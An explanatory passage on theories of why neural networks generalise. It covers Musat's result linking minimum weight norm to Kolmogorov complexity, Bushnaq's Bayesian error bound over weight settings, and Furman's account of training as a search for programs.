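Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, and networks trained this way often generalise better. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Its theorem concerns transformers that can apply the same layers any number of times, have unlimited memory, and store each weight with fixed precision. These networks can carry out any computation.

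We can measure a network's total weight by adding up the sizes of its weights in multiples of the smallest size allowed. Musat proves that the lowest total among all networks computing a given function is approximately K/log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The ratio of the lowest total to K/log₂ K approaches 1 as K grows.

A network with k nonzero weights has a description of about k × log₂ k bits. The logarithm appears because most of those bits encode the positions of the weights. Conversely, a network can store a program in its pattern of zero and nonzero weights and then run it.

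For a K of a million bits, the formula gives a total of about 50,000, which is far from exact. The terms that the limit ignores are still large at such sizes, so the construction in the proof would need about 376,000 nonzero weights just to store a program of a million bits.

Musat also shows that, again in the limit, the network with the lowest combined loss and penalty gives nearly the shortest two-part code for the data if weight decay has the right strength. He acknowledges that this result applies only to the best possible network, not the one that training reaches. No program could always find the network with the smallest total weight for a given output, because its results would give a better estimate of K than any program can compute.

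The theorem also sets no limit on how long the network runs, so it is a result about idealised compression, with weights in place of program text. A looped network with small weights could store file D's generator and seed and use them to print the file, but weight decay wouldn't help an efficient training procedure find that network.

The link between small weights and short programs also does not extend to networks with random weights. Musat shows that if we choose the weights of ever larger networks of this type independently at random, either almost none of the networks have a small total weight or almost none ever produce output. The preference that Goldblum and colleagues found in untrained language models therefore needs a different explanation.

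### Learning with all possible weights

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives an error bound for a Bayesian learner that considers every setting of a network's weights within some range. The learner starts by treating these settings as equally likely, then gives more probability to those that predict the labels well, and averages the settings' forecasts. This resembles Solomonoff induction, with weight settings in place of programs.

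Suppose some setting of the weights predicts well, and a fraction 2^−C of all settings give forecasts within ε bits of its forecasts on every input. Over N examples, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the good setting by at most C + Nε bits. If C is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, the excess over a million examples is at most 2,000 bits. C takes the place of program length, and it is small if many settings compute nearly the same function as the good one.

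The bound doesn't require independent examples, so it still holds if the type of input changes. Bushnaq's example is a network that learns to classify animals from outdoor photographs and then has to classify indoor ones. The Occam bound gives no guarantee in that situation.

But the new guarantee limits only the total excess, not how it is spread across inputs. If many settings agree on outdoor photographs but disagree on indoor ones, all 2,000 bits could fall on the first indoor photographs. The good setting must also predict well on both kinds of photograph, and the close match must hold for every input that might occur.

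The bound applies to an idealised Bayesian learner that averages over all the settings of a network, which nobody can do exactly for a large one. If the network can represent a pseudorandom function, this learner will eventually predict the function's labels, because some of the settings contain the key. No efficient learner can do this, so the bound can't hold for gradient descent in general. Bushnaq leaves open which kinds of network favour the same functions as a mixture of short, fast programs would.

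### Training as a search for programs

Zach Furman describes deep learning as a search for programs. He compares a network to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of components that engineers can configure into different circuits. Every configuration file for a given chip has the same length, but some circuits are much simpler than others. Similarly, networks with the same number of weights can carry out simple or complicated procedures, because some weights may be redundant or have no effect. Furman calls the procedure a network carries out its effective program.

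One objection to this account is that generalisation depends only on the function a network computes. If a lookup table for modular addition and a method that calculates the sums are both correct on every input, they compute the same function and generalise equally well. It might therefore be enough to say that training finds simple functions.

Furman replies that gradient descent changes a network's current weights a little at a time rather than working with functions directly, so what it can reach depends on the network's current procedure and on the slightly different ones nearby. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore develop differently under further training. Even if a short program for the data exists, gradient descent can find it only if a series of small improvements leads to it.

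A pseudorandom function is an extreme case. Furman thinks that gradient descent, unlike the Bayesian learner, will practically never use the settings that contain the key. With a typical design, a nearly correct key has no lower loss than a random one, so the loss doesn't guide gradient descent towards the correct key.

Furman thinks the Bayesian account may nevertheless explain most of why networks generalise. Of the theoretical accounts described here, his deals most directly with the rules that training finds, but it is also the least precise. He acknowledges that an effective program is hard to define and looks to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks, for a definition. Without one, researchers can describe the procedures inside particular small networks after training, but they can't use the account to predict which short programs gradient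 descent will find.
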